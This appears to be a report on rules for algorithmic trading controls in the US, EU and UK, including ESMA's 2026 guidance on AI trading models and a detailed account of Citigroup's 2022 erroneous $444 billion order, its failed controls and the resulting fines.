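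The American circuit breakers tripped on four days in March 2020, and on three of those days the S&P 500 closed down more than 7%. They did not stop the fall, which is unsurprising because investors were reacting to real news about the pandemic. This evidence suggests that a pause works best when buyers are briefly absent and helps much less when they have changed their minds about what shares are worth. A short pause should also cause less of a rush to sell, because traders have less reason to fear being unable to trade.

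FIA's 2024 guide similarly recommends that exchanges keep markets trading where they can, use interruptions sparingly, recalculate price bands often and reopen with enough information to attract buyers and sellers. It also recommends publishing the exact thresholds so that firms can plan for them. This is fair to traders, but it also lets anyone who wants to exit before a halt see how close the market is to one.

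### Regulation AT and its replacement

Because the Market Access Rule does not cover futures, the CFTC proposed a broader rule for those markets in November 2015, called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required pre-trade controls at three levels, the trading firm, its clearing firm and the exchange. A revised version in 2016 would have required them only at the exchange and at either the trading firm or its clearing firm.

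Trading firms that used algorithms for their own account would also have had to register with the CFTC, as Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) explains. They would have had to test new code, record every significant change to it, and report to the exchanges each year on four controls. According to Rappaport and colleagues, these were limits on message frequency, execution frequency, order price and order size.

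The industry fought the proposal for nearly five years. In June 2020, the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw it and four to one to propose three general principles instead, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). In its withdrawal notice, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC rejected the detailed controls, the compulsory registration and a plan to let officials see firms' source code without a subpoena.

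The CFTC adopted the principles that December and published them as *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). They apply to exchanges rather than traders. An exchange must have rules for its participants that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls, and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The exchange decides which controls to use.

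Supporters of principles-based rules object to a fixed list of controls for much the same reasons the SEC gave for not setting dollar limits. FIA, for example, doubts that anyone could devise a message throttle limit to suit every strategy and product. An exchange knows its own market and can change a setting much faster than a federal agency can amend a rule. Firms also regard their source code as their most valuable secret, and had good reason to object to handing it over without a court's involvement.

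The argument for detailed rules is that a firm can satisfy a vague duty on paper without having the control that matters. Knight failed to notice that it lacked a capital threshold, even though a rule explicitly required one, and a general duty to manage risk would have made the gap even easier to miss. The annual reports would also have given someone outside the firm a chance to ask about its limits before an accident. An exchange may also be reluctant to impose strict rules on firms whose trading fees it depends on, although it has a strong interest in keeping its market working.

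Regulation AT would have given firms considerable freedom in setting their limits, which weakens the objection that one size does not fit all. The dispute over source code also had little to do with limits, and the CFTC could have dropped the source code provision while keeping the layered controls and the reports. The argument for principles-based rules is stronger on cost, because many firms that had never caused a problem would have had to pay for registration and reporting.

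FIA's 2024 guide recommends versions of all four controls that firms would have had to report on. It suggests order-size limits at the trader, the broker and the exchange, much like the three levels in the 2015 proposal. The industry therefore objected less to the controls than to having a regulator require them. The guide is not binding, and no one has to report whether they follow it, though a firm that ignores it may break its exchange's rules.

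## The European rules under MiFID II

The EU made tests of trading code compulsory while the CFTC was still arguing over whether to require them of futures firms. The EU rules took effect on 3 January 2018, and their general duties are in Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). According to *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*, a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, a firm that trades by algorithm must have resilient systems with enough capacity and suitable limits. It must also prevent those systems from sending incorrect orders and make sure that nobody can use them for market abuse.

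MiFID II is a directive, so it binds governments, which have to write it into national law. The detailed rules are in a regulation that applies to firms directly, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standard"). Like the US Market Access Rule, which concentrates on the gateway between the customer and the exchange, RTS 6 requires checks at that gateway. It also covers how a firm tests, releases, watches and changes its algorithms, and what its staff need to know about them.

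The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The *MiFID RTS 6* entry in the glossary of the FCA, the British regulator, describes the UK version as part of UK law, so firms in London and Amsterdam work under largely the same text.

### What counts as algorithmic trading

Article 4 of MiFID II (*Directive 2014/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

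Only some order routers count as algorithmic trading. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares at no more than €20. A simple router finds the exchange with the best price and sends the order there unchanged. It chooses only the venue, so it is not trading algorithmically. A smart router might send 600 shares to one exchange, wait, then cancel whatever has not traded and try elsewhere. The rules apply to this router because it chooses quantities and timing. Hogan Lovells (2016), another law firm, found this distinction in the preamble to a related Commission regulation, and ESMA kept it in its 2026 briefing. Knight's router split parent orders into child orders, so in Europe it would have counted as an algorithm in its own right.

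Software that looks for trading opportunities is harder to classify. If a program flags a share as cheap and a trader then decides on the price and quantity and enters the order by hand, this is not algorithmic trading. If the program instead passes its signal to conventional software that sets the price, ESMA treats the signal model as part of the algorithmic trading, even though the model never sends an order itself.

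Whether the rules apply therefore depends on how the output is used, not on how sophisticated the model is. They can cover a ten-line script that times orders but not a neural network that advises a person. This makes some sense, because a person entering orders by hand cannot send 1,000 a second. But it also leaves out a trader who follows every algorithm's recommendation without thinking, as long as she still chooses the price and quantity. ESMA is more concerned about firms that misread the definition, fail to report their algorithms and so never test them. It regards professional trading without any algorithm as an exception now.

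### One algorithm from design to retirement

Suppose a firm in Amsterdam trades with its own money. It writes an algorithm that buys a share on one exchange and sells it on another where the price is higher.

A firm using a trading algorithm for the first time must notify its national regulator and the regulator of any exchange where it trades as a member. This duty applies to the firm as a whole, so it does not need permission for each new algorithm. The national regulator can then ask for a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems and its main controls.

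Under RTS 6, the firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests should ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm also runs conformance tests for both exchanges to check that the algorithm interacts properly with each matching engine and reads the price data correctly. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the release. The firm's compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm works.

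Before release, the firm sets limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. In the example, the firm might start with five companies' shares on two exchanges, orders of up to €20,000 and a position of up to €100,000, and raise these figures after a few weeks without problems. The preamble to RTS 6 calls for "cautious" limits, but the article requires only "predefined" ones. A firm that started at full size would ignore the rule's purpose, though a regulator might find it hard to prove that the firm had breached the wording.

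Once the algorithm is live, the firm must apply price collars and limit the value and volume of each order and the number of messages sent. The collars must work over a period of time as well as order by order. An algorithm that pushes a price up 1% at a time will pass a 5% collar indefinitely if the collar compares each order only with the last trade. If the collar also compares the order with the price a minute earlier, it will stop the algorithm after about five steps. The firm must also set market and credit risk limits, based partly on its capital and experience, and automatically block or cancel orders that could breach its risk thresholds.

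None of these checks would necessarily catch an algorithm that repeats a losing trade. Suppose a stale data feed shows the second exchange paying €20.10 for a share when it is paying €19.90. The algorithm buys 500 shares at €20.00, sells them at €19.90 and loses €50. It repeats this ten times a second, losing €500 a second. Each order is worth about €10,000 and priced close to the market, 20 orders a second is not unusual, and the position returns to zero after every round, so it never reaches a position limit.

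RTS 6 deals with this by requiring a throttle on repeated execution, which switches the system off after a set number of repetitions. If the firm sets the limit at 200, the algorithm in the example stops after 20 seconds with a loss of €10,000.

RTS 6 allows a firm to override a block on an order only in exceptional circumstances, temporarily and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. At Goldman, one employee lifted whole throttles, which let through thousands of orders that nobody had looked at. The European procedure would have required someone to examine a particular trade, and that person might have noticed the $1 price.

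While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge of it and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average pace, a firm would build up another $12.5 million of positions in that time. The time limit covers only the alert, and people must then respond "as soon as possible". The alert is therefore a poor substitute for a hard block when failures are fast, although it would have been a great improvement on PMON, which sent no automatic alerts. The firm must also be able to calculate its outstanding exposure in real time, whereas Goldman did so every 30 minutes.

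If the algorithm goes wrong, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue. It must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. The article on this kill function covers only cancellation, which is of little use if the algorithm sends new orders a moment later. A separate article on business continuity requires the firm to have arrangements for shutting the algorithm down and a plan for managing the positions left behind. It also requires a policy on when to use the kill function; Knight's staff had no such policy when their router failed.

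A substantial update to an algorithm requires new tests and a new authorisation, and the firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. ESMA's briefing defines a material change as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, such as a new data feed, use in a new market, or a change to the thresholds of the controls themselves. The firm must tell the traders in charge, the compliance function and the risk function about any change to what its systems do. Goldman's monitoring unit, Mission Control, had not heard about the previous day's software change, but the European rules might not have required the firm to tell such a unit.

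Every year the firm must assess itself against the rules and fix any problems it finds. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a department, and senior management approves it. As part of the assessment, the firm tests its systems and controls with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This is a reasonable test for a busy market, and it might have shown that PMON tended to fall behind. But a runaway algorithm can send far more than double the normal traffic, so passing the test does not prove that the controls would keep up with one.

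RTS 6 has no article on retiring an algorithm. Its general duties still apply when a firm stops using one, so someone must review a material change to the live systems, and a high-frequency firm must keep its order records for five years. But RTS 6 does not require the firm to delete the old code. This omission is surprising because the Commission adopted the regulation in 2016, after Knight had lost $460 million through Power Peg, an algorithm it had stopped using nine years before the loss.

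### Clients with direct access and the duties of venues

Some firms let clients trade directly on an exchange under the firm's trading code. EU law calls this direct electronic access. It includes sponsored access, in which client orders don't pass through the firm's systems. The firm must put every client order through its own pre-trade controls, separate from any that the client runs, and only the firm may change the settings of its controls. As in the US, the firm may use an exchange's or a vendor's software for these controls. The controls on sponsored access must be as strict as those on orders that pass through the firm's systems.

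The firm must also investigate clients before accepting them, including their strategies, past trading, finances and disciplinary history, and reassess their systems every year. A client may pass its access on to its own clients, in which case the firm must be able to tell their order streams apart but does not have to know who they are. The firm can then cut off one problematic stream in a pooled account without stopping the others.

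Delegated Regulation 2017/584 (European Commission, 2017) places matching duties on trading venues, including traditional exchanges and organised trading systems run by banks and brokers. As published in 2017, it requires a venue to offer members a way to test their connection, and to make them certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing disorder. The venue must limit how many orders each member can send per second, run its own pre-trade controls, and be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. It also needs a kill function to cancel a member's orders when the member cannot do so itself. Its systems must handle twice the highest number of messages per second recorded in the previous five years.

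Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers*, a reprint of an ESMA announcement from April 2025, reports that ESMA had sent the Commission a draft to simplify these rules and make venues' circuit breakers more alike. In Britain, the FCA's *CP26/30*, a consultation open until 16 October 2026, includes a plan to move the UK version into the FCA's own handbook. The FCA could then amend it more easily, as supporters of principles-based rules would like.

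### How the European and American rules differ

| | US Market Access Rule | MiFID II and RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers with market access | Firms that trade by algorithm, and firms that give clients direct access |
| Futures | Not covered | Covered |
| Testing code before release | Not mentioned, though the SEC penalised Knight for poor testing | Required, and again after a substantial update |
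| Limit on the whole firm's exposure | Required, and must block orders | Market and credit limits required, with firm-wide controls "where appropriate" |
| Who chooses the trading limits | The broker | The firm, or the access provider for its clients' orders |
| Figures fixed by law | No figures for the checks | Alerts within five seconds, stress tests at twice the six-month peak |
| Annual sign-off | Chief executive certifies | Risk function reports, internal audit checks, senior management approves |

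In Europe, an order from an algorithmic trading firm can therefore pass through two sets of compulsory checks, the firm's own and its access provider's. The SEC decided against requiring several layers, partly to avoid delay. The European arrangement is slower and more expensive, but if the trading firm's controls fail, the access provider's are still in place. A firm that is itself a member of the exchange and sends orders there directly, as Knight did, has only the venue's checks as a backup.

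The American wording is stricter about the aggregate limit that Knight lacked, because RTS 6 leaves more room to argue about which exposures a firm's "risk thresholds" should cover.

Neither the European nor the American rules set a maximum order or position size. The few numbers in RTS 6 concern alerts, capacity and record-keeping. But RTS 6 requires firms to block orders of an "uncommonly large" size, which gives supervisors a standard for judging a firm's limit. An order for 4 million shares is plainly uncommon in a stock that trades 79,000 a day, so Merrill's limit of 5 million would have been hard to defend. A European firm could argue for a limit of 50,000 shares, though, much as an American firm would.

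### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how firms follow these rules. It covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server so that an order in breach of a limit could not leave the firm, a safeguard that Knight lacked between its router and the market.

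The weaknesses were mostly in the organisation around the controls. Some firms had not written down who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly and so had little basis for challenging a trader. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. The better firms replayed past market crises in their tests and added new ones as they happened, while others tested only a narrow range of scenarios, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's tests. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a request for information, that it had required attestations from two firms, which are formal assurances that a firm will put something right.

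This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because the FCA relied on each firm's self-assessment and supporting documents, data requests and meetings. It does not report testing whether the firms' systems would reject an order over a limit, and it published none of the limits. Knight's documents had also described controls that its staff considered sufficient. But an outside supervisor read these documents without waiting for a loss, and all ten firms knew they might have to defend them. The FCA also found that the self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018.

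A mistaken Citigroup order set off a flash crash in Nordic shares in May 2022. In response, ESMA and the national regulators sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. ESMA (2024) then announced a joint examination of pre-trade controls across the EU. It covered how firms choose their limits, their use of hard and soft blocks, how these fit with credit limits, and who oversees them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024). Most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but ESMA concluded that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

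ESMA did not publish how many firms fell short or by how much. The contrast with the FCA's finding may only reflect the firms involved, because specialist trading firms depend on their software to survive, while an ordinary investment firm may treat it as a tool it bought from someone else. Neither regulator reported how often the controls stop a bad order.

### The 2026 guidance and AI

The examination led to the supervisory briefing of 26 February 2026. ESMA (2026) describes it as a non-binding tool to align national supervisors' practices, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. The briefing covers key definitions, governance, testing and outsourcing, and adds guidance on pre-trade controls. Under that guidance, firms should document how they choose each limit, support the choice with quantitative data, and count how often each control triggers. They should test the controls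 before using them, and again after an incident or a major change in the market. These counts would have been useful at Merrill, although a limit that never triggers may be either sensible or far too high.

The briefing also addresses AI, which neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions. ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals an AI model might produce when setting their limits, and to cover AI in their annual self-assessments. It suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

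Suppose a model retrains every night and its typical order grows by 1% each time. No single change looks important, but after 100 nights the orders are 2.7 times as large. A hard block set in advance would eventually stop them. However, if the firm keeps recalibrating the block to the model's recent orders, the block will rise with them. ESMA's advice to update limits with current data is sensible for market conditions, which the firm doesn't choose, but riskier for data on the algorithm's behaviour.

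ESMA also argues that trading algorithms should be explainable, because the rules require compliance staff to understand in general terms how they operate. This goes further than the legal text, since a compliance officer can know what a neural network trades, what data it uses and what limits apply to it without being able to explain why it bought a particular share at 10:03. Requiring such explanations would help detect market manipulation, where the reason for an order can matter, but a cap on order size works equally well whether or not anyone can explain the order.

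The EU's separate AI Act adds little for now. Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, which is subject to annual review. An AI trading system that deals directly with people may have to disclose that it is an AI, but the limits on what it can send to a market still come from RTS 6.

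## Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, more than four years after the European rules took effect in London, a Citigroup trader tried to sell $58 million of shares and instead created orders worth $444 billion. Citigroup's limits at several points between the trader and the market stopped most of that amount. The bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares, and prices fell sharply across Europe for a few minutes.

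The fullest account of the day is the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the bank's London trading firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, investigated separately. Its *Final Notice* (2024) also covers the four years before the accident, when the firm had several smaller accidents and many warnings. Citigroup settled with both regulators and, according to the FCA, did not dispute the FCA's findings.

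### How $58 million became $444 billion

That morning a client asked to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup with an exposure of about $1.1 billion. To protect itself against a fall in share prices, the bank planned to sell the shares that make up the index. A trader on its Delta One desk, which handles such products, began with $58 million of European shares.

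A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE accepted either the basket's value in dollars or the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so PTE created orders in 349 stocks, which both regulators valued at $444 billion in total.

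The trader then checked the basket's size in a field that normally showed its value at the previous day's closing price. The outside data feed that supplied this price was not working, so PTE used -1 instead, and the field showed -58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million, and a minus sign would hardly have looked odd on a sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

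Multiplying by -1 changes only a number's sign, so while the feed was down, this field would have appeared to confirm any figure typed into the wrong box. A blank field or an error message would have been much safer, because the trader would have had to look for the value elsewhere.

### A pop-up with 711 warnings

At 08:56, PTE displayed a pop-up listing 711 warnings, about two for each stock. Most of them came from two soft blocks, one on orders above $50 million and the other on orders above 30% of a stock's average daily volume. The list also included hard blocks on orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The pop-up showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list meant going through 40 screens.

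The most useful warning was near the bottom, from a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. It should have shown the basket's total value, but because of the broken data feed it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" was Citigroup's term for the value of a whole basket.) The missing feed had therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the warning that should have caught the error.

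The pop-up let the trader cancel everything or override the soft warnings. The trader overrode them without scrolling down. PTE removed the 58 orders that had hit a hard block. It then displayed a final confirmation prompt for the other 291, this time with their correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

That last click is the hardest to excuse, since the figure on the screen was nearly 3,400 times the intended sale. The PRA describes the trader as experienced, but experience with this system may have made the trader more likely to click through. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a PTE warning that turned out to matter, and told the bank that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. Traders on the desk may have become used to dismissing warnings because so many were false alarms, as may also have happened at Goldman.

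In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. Counting the overrides would have shown how often traders dismissed warnings, and perhaps which warnings were worth removing.

A better pop-up could have stated in one line that the basket was worth $444 billion, against a limit of $100 million. PTE evidently had the data to calculate a total, because it displayed one in the next window. If it had also made the trader retype the value, as ESMA now recommends for soft blocks, the trader would have had to enter a number in the hundreds of billions.

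### What happened to the order at each stage

The remaining 291 orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system. The trader had chosen an algorithm that aims for the day's volume-weighted average price (VWAP). It spreads each parent order over the day, following the stock's usual trading pattern, so it never sent the market anything close to the full amount.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
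|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended, and live until cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold, from 283 of the 284 orders | | $1.4 billion |

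CitiSmart rejected seven orders because data was missing or a market was closed for the holiday, so the holiday contributed as much as the bank's limits to stopping that $7 billion. Four automatic controls caused the 242 suspensions. A message throttle appears to have caused most of them, since the PRA counts 234 alerts about message rates. A throttle does not measure an order's value, but huge orders produce many child orders, and here it probably caught far more of the mistake than any of CitiSmart's other checks.

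No one reacted to the suspensions. At 09:07 the trader opened a different system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The trader expected a long position of $1.075 billion but found a short one of $800 million, which was growing quickly and was concentrated in European shares. It took several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30.

The sales averaged about $1.7 million a second over nearly 14 minutes. At that pace, Citigroup sold about $350 million of shares in the three and a half minutes it took to cancel the order after the trader discovered the error. European rules required the firm to be able to cancel all its orders immediately, so it is troubling in itself that cancelling took several attempts.

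### The fall in share prices

Within five minutes of the first sale, an index of large European companies outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from the previous close. Nasdaq Stockholm (2024), which later disciplined Citigroup, reported larger falls in the Nordic markets, of about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, and said that prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after seven minutes. Fortune (2022) reported drops of about 3% in the main French and Dutch indices and more than 5% in Belgium's.

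The fall briefly wiped out €300 billion of market value, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. That is more than 200 times the value of the shares Citigroup sold. Britain had a bank holiday that day, so there were fewer buyers than usual. John Plassard, a director at the Swiss firm Mirabaud, told Bloomberg that the problem was less the mistake than the algorithms and stop orders it set off.

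The British regulators wrote only that the sales coincided with the fall. Nasdaq Stockholm's disciplinary committee saw no reason to doubt that the trader's actions and the weak controls had started and mostly caused the fall. The timing, and the exchange's finding that Citigroup was the main seller, support the committee's conclusion. Other traders' software may have deepened the fall, but it was reacting to Citigroup's orders.

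Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. The options exchanges had rescued Goldman, but Citigroup got no such help. A spokeswoman for Nasdaq in Stockholm said that day that the exchange saw no reason to cancel any trades, according to investingLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022). Investors who sold in those few minutes therefore also had to accept the low prices.

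### The missing and badly set controls

PTE in London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the bank never added it to the European version of the software. Both regulators call such a block the primary control against mistakes in basket size.

Limits on each stock could not serve the same purpose. With 349 stocks and a limit of $2 billion on each, a basket could in principle reach $698 billion without any order exceeding the limit. The limit was also far too high for the desk's ordinary work. The intended basket of $58 million averaged about $166,000 a stock, so the limit was about 12,000 times the average order.

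PTE had a hard block on orders sent straight to the market that exceeded 95% of a stock's average daily volume. The block did not apply to orders sent through CitiSmart's algorithms, presumably because an algorithm can spread a large order over time. That is a fair reason for a looser limit, but some limit was still needed, because no algorithm can sensibly sell more than a day's volume in a day. The FCA found that the 95% limit would have blocked every order in the basket.

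CitiSmart suspended an order if the stock's price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Until March 2020 the limit was 5%, so if a share was at €100 when the order arrived, the algorithm would stop selling at €95. The desk that ran the control then raised the limit to 15%, or €85 in this example, because the pandemic was making prices swing. Nobody reviewed the new limit in the 26 months before the accident.

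Raising the limit was reasonable in March 2020, when a 5% trigger would have interrupted many good orders, but Citigroup should have set an end date for the change. On 2 May 2022 the 15% trigger suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators say that a 5% trigger would have reduced the sales, though neither estimates by how much. It would probably have helped most in the Nordic countries, where whole indices fell by more than 5%, and less in Paris or Amsterdam. Because such a trigger acts only after prices have fallen, it can only limit the damage from an accident.

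The team that normally monitored the bank's internal algorithmic orders was on leave that morning. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, monitoring passed to a desk whose main job was to look after outside clients' orders. The monitoring team was understaffed even on normal days, with one post vacant for a year.

Within seconds of the basket's arrival, the covering desk's screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, all linked to one desk and one trader. The covering desk's staff did not pass the alerts on because they were answering clients who wanted to know why the market was falling. They phoned other desks and searched the newswires for a cause, and learned that their own bank was responsible only after the trader had cancelled the order.

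A second team was responsible for monitoring for disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 message-rate alerts, so the team saw only eight. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup tested the controls in each of its systems separately and never sent a trial order through the whole chain. An accident in January 2021 had shown the danger of this. The bank switched off a check in its order router because CitiSmart already performed the same check earlier in the chain. A software bug then disabled three other controls in the router, including the one against duplicate orders.

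Nobody noticed the bug for four months. In May 2021 the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and created more than a million in half an hour. The exchange spotted the problem first. Citigroup's monitoring staff had no alerts because the bug had disabled the controls that generated them.

Testers might have checked the whole chain in PTE's case by entering an absurdly large basket, clicking through the soft blocks and recording what reached the market. That would have exposed the missing basket limit. It would have revealed the false value on the screen only if they had also cut the data feed, which they might not have thought to do.

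### The same order under the new limits

Citigroup changed the main limits within 11 days of the mistaken order. The table shows how each new limit would have affected the same $444 billion basket if it had been the only change.

| Control | On 2 May 2022 | Afterwards | Effect on the same basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block on the basket's value | None | $4 billion | Rejects the whole basket |
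| Hard block on value per stock | $2 billion | $250 million | Passes at most $73 billion, instead of $196 billion |
| Hard block on share of daily volume | None for algorithmic orders | 95% | Rejects every order |
| Suspension after a price move | 15% | 5% | Suspends more orders, once prices have fallen |

The $73 billion is an upper bound, reached only if all 291 orders that passed on the day were exactly at the new limit of $250 million. Tightening the limit on each stock would still have left a dangerous amount to trade, while either of the two missing hard blocks would have kept the whole basket from the market.

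The new $4 billion basket limit is still about 69 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell. If the trader had used the right field but added an extra zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million and passed under the new limit. Two extra zeros would have made it $5.8 billion, which the block would reject. For baskets between $100 million and $4 billion, Citigroup still depends mainly on a soft block and on the trader's attention to it.

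The $4 billion hard block was generous but not absurd, because a much lower one would have interfered with legitimate business. The client's trade that morning was worth about $1.1 billion, so the desk could have had a good reason to sell several hundred million dollars of shares at once.

The harm a basket just under the limit could do depends on how the trader sends it. On 2 May the VWAP algorithm sold $1.4 billion in 14 minutes. Even if all of that had come from the 42 orders that no control suspended, the algorithm would have sold less than 6% of their value. At that rate, it would sell no more than about $220 million of a $3.9 billion basket before someone cancelled it, and probably much less. If the trader sent the orders for immediate execution, the bank could sell far more than it did on 2 May.

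Citigroup could narrow this gap by checking each protective sale against the client trade it offsets, the kind of comparison that Knight's router lacked. A basket meant to offset $1.1 billion of exposure should never exceed $1.1 billion. However, the desk would have to book the client's trade before the check could run, and at 09:07 on 2 May the trader was still checking whether a colleague had done so.

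### Partial success or a failure after years of warnings

A more favorable reading is that Citigroup's layers of control worked, though imperfectly. The bank sold only 0.3% of the basket. Hard blocks in PTE stopped 56% of it by value, and suspensions in CitiSmart held back another 37%. The second layer thus caught much of what the first had missed, as intended. The loss was about a tenth of Knight's. In a statement quoted by Zawya, Citigroup described the event as an "individual error". The bank said on the day that it had identified and corrected the mistake within minutes.

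The controls were only partly responsible for this outcome. The last $24.6 billion was live until the trader happened to open another screen. Otherwise, the algorithm would have kept selling. The suspensions were also provisional, since monitoring staff could release suspended orders back to the market.

The hard blocks caught more than half of the basket because the mistake was so large, which is another reason the percentage is misleading. A basket 100 times larger than intended would have been worth $5.8 billion. Under the limits in force on 2 May, a stock in that basket would have reached the $2 billion ceiling only if it made up more than a third of the total, so PTE's hard blocks would almost certainly have stopped none of it. The $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold was 24 times what the trader intended, which is a better measure of the damage than a share of $444 billion.

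Citigroup had repeated warnings that its controls were weak, which supports the harsher reading. In May 2018 the bank lost $2.7 million after it bought two million shares in a closing auction without making the matching sale. In 2019 the PRA called Citigroup's control environment a key risk. In August 2020 the regulator wrote to a group of firms, including Citigroup, about the need for automatic hard and soft blocks on large trades, and in November it told Citigroup that its preventive controls, including pre-trade checks, were insufficient. It again found the bank's controls below its expectations in November 2021, and in January 2022 it said preventive controls still needed fixing.

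Citigroup's own staff had reached similar conclusions. An audit of the Delta One business in November 2020 tested 31 controls, of which 28 were manual, and judged only 61% of them effective. When the bank assessed itself for the PRA in March 2021, it found weaknesses on all 11 issues the regulator had raised and drew up 59 actions. Traders in another part of the equities business had meanwhile changed a limit on the size of electronic quotes about 985 times in 14 months without approval, not knowing that bank policy required it.

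In response, Citigroup fixed a large majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found, hired an outside consultant to check some of the work, and reported regularly to the PRA, which acknowledged considerable progress in 2021. Most of the warnings were broad, covering booking systems, manual processes and oversight, and none of those described in the PRA's notice pointed to the missing basket limit. A manager could have worked through a long list of repairs in good faith without adding that limit, the repair that mattered most in May 2022.

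Even so, the harsher reading is more convincing on whether Citigroup should have prevented the accident. Its auditors had specifically identified the unmonitored overrides in PTE nearly two years earlier. The bank had used the basket limit in New York for nine years and installed it in London 11 days after the accident, so the limit was neither new nor expensive. The first reading does explain why the loss was not many times larger than $48 million, since Citigroup had more than a pop-up between its traders and the market.

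### Penalties and repairs

In May 2024 the FCA fined the London firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling early. The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that used PTE since May 2013, the month New York got its basket limit. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA on the case.

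In July 2022 the PRA ordered an independent review. The reviewer found that Citigroup had promptly brought in senior staff after the error and taken steps to prevent another, but also found further weaknesses, including the lack of tests across the whole chain. When the penalties were imposed, the firm did not expect to finish the fixes arising from its internal reports until the end of 2025.

BaFin, the German regulator, separately fined a sister company in Germany €12,975,000, according to BaFin's *Announcement Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The order is final. The German company had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to the London firm, but BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) explains that the German company remained responsible for the design of its trading system. A company that relies on another's controls therefore has a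 reason to examine them before something goes wrong.

BaFin says the person who made the error was one of the German company's traders, but the FCA places the trader on the London firm's desk. The trader may have acted for both, since the German company was the member of the Nordic exchanges where many of the shares were sold. The British and German fines totaled about $92 million, nearly twice the trading loss.

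Two of those exchanges also penalised the German company. Nasdaq Stockholm fined it 6 million Swedish kronor, and Nasdaq Helsinki reprimanded it and fined it €350,000, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Among other complaints, the Stockholm exchange said the company had not kept its contact details up to date. An exchange needs to know whom to call when one member is driving prices down, and on 2 May the Citigroup staff who could have answered were still looking for the cause.

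## What the enforcement record shows about how well the limits hold

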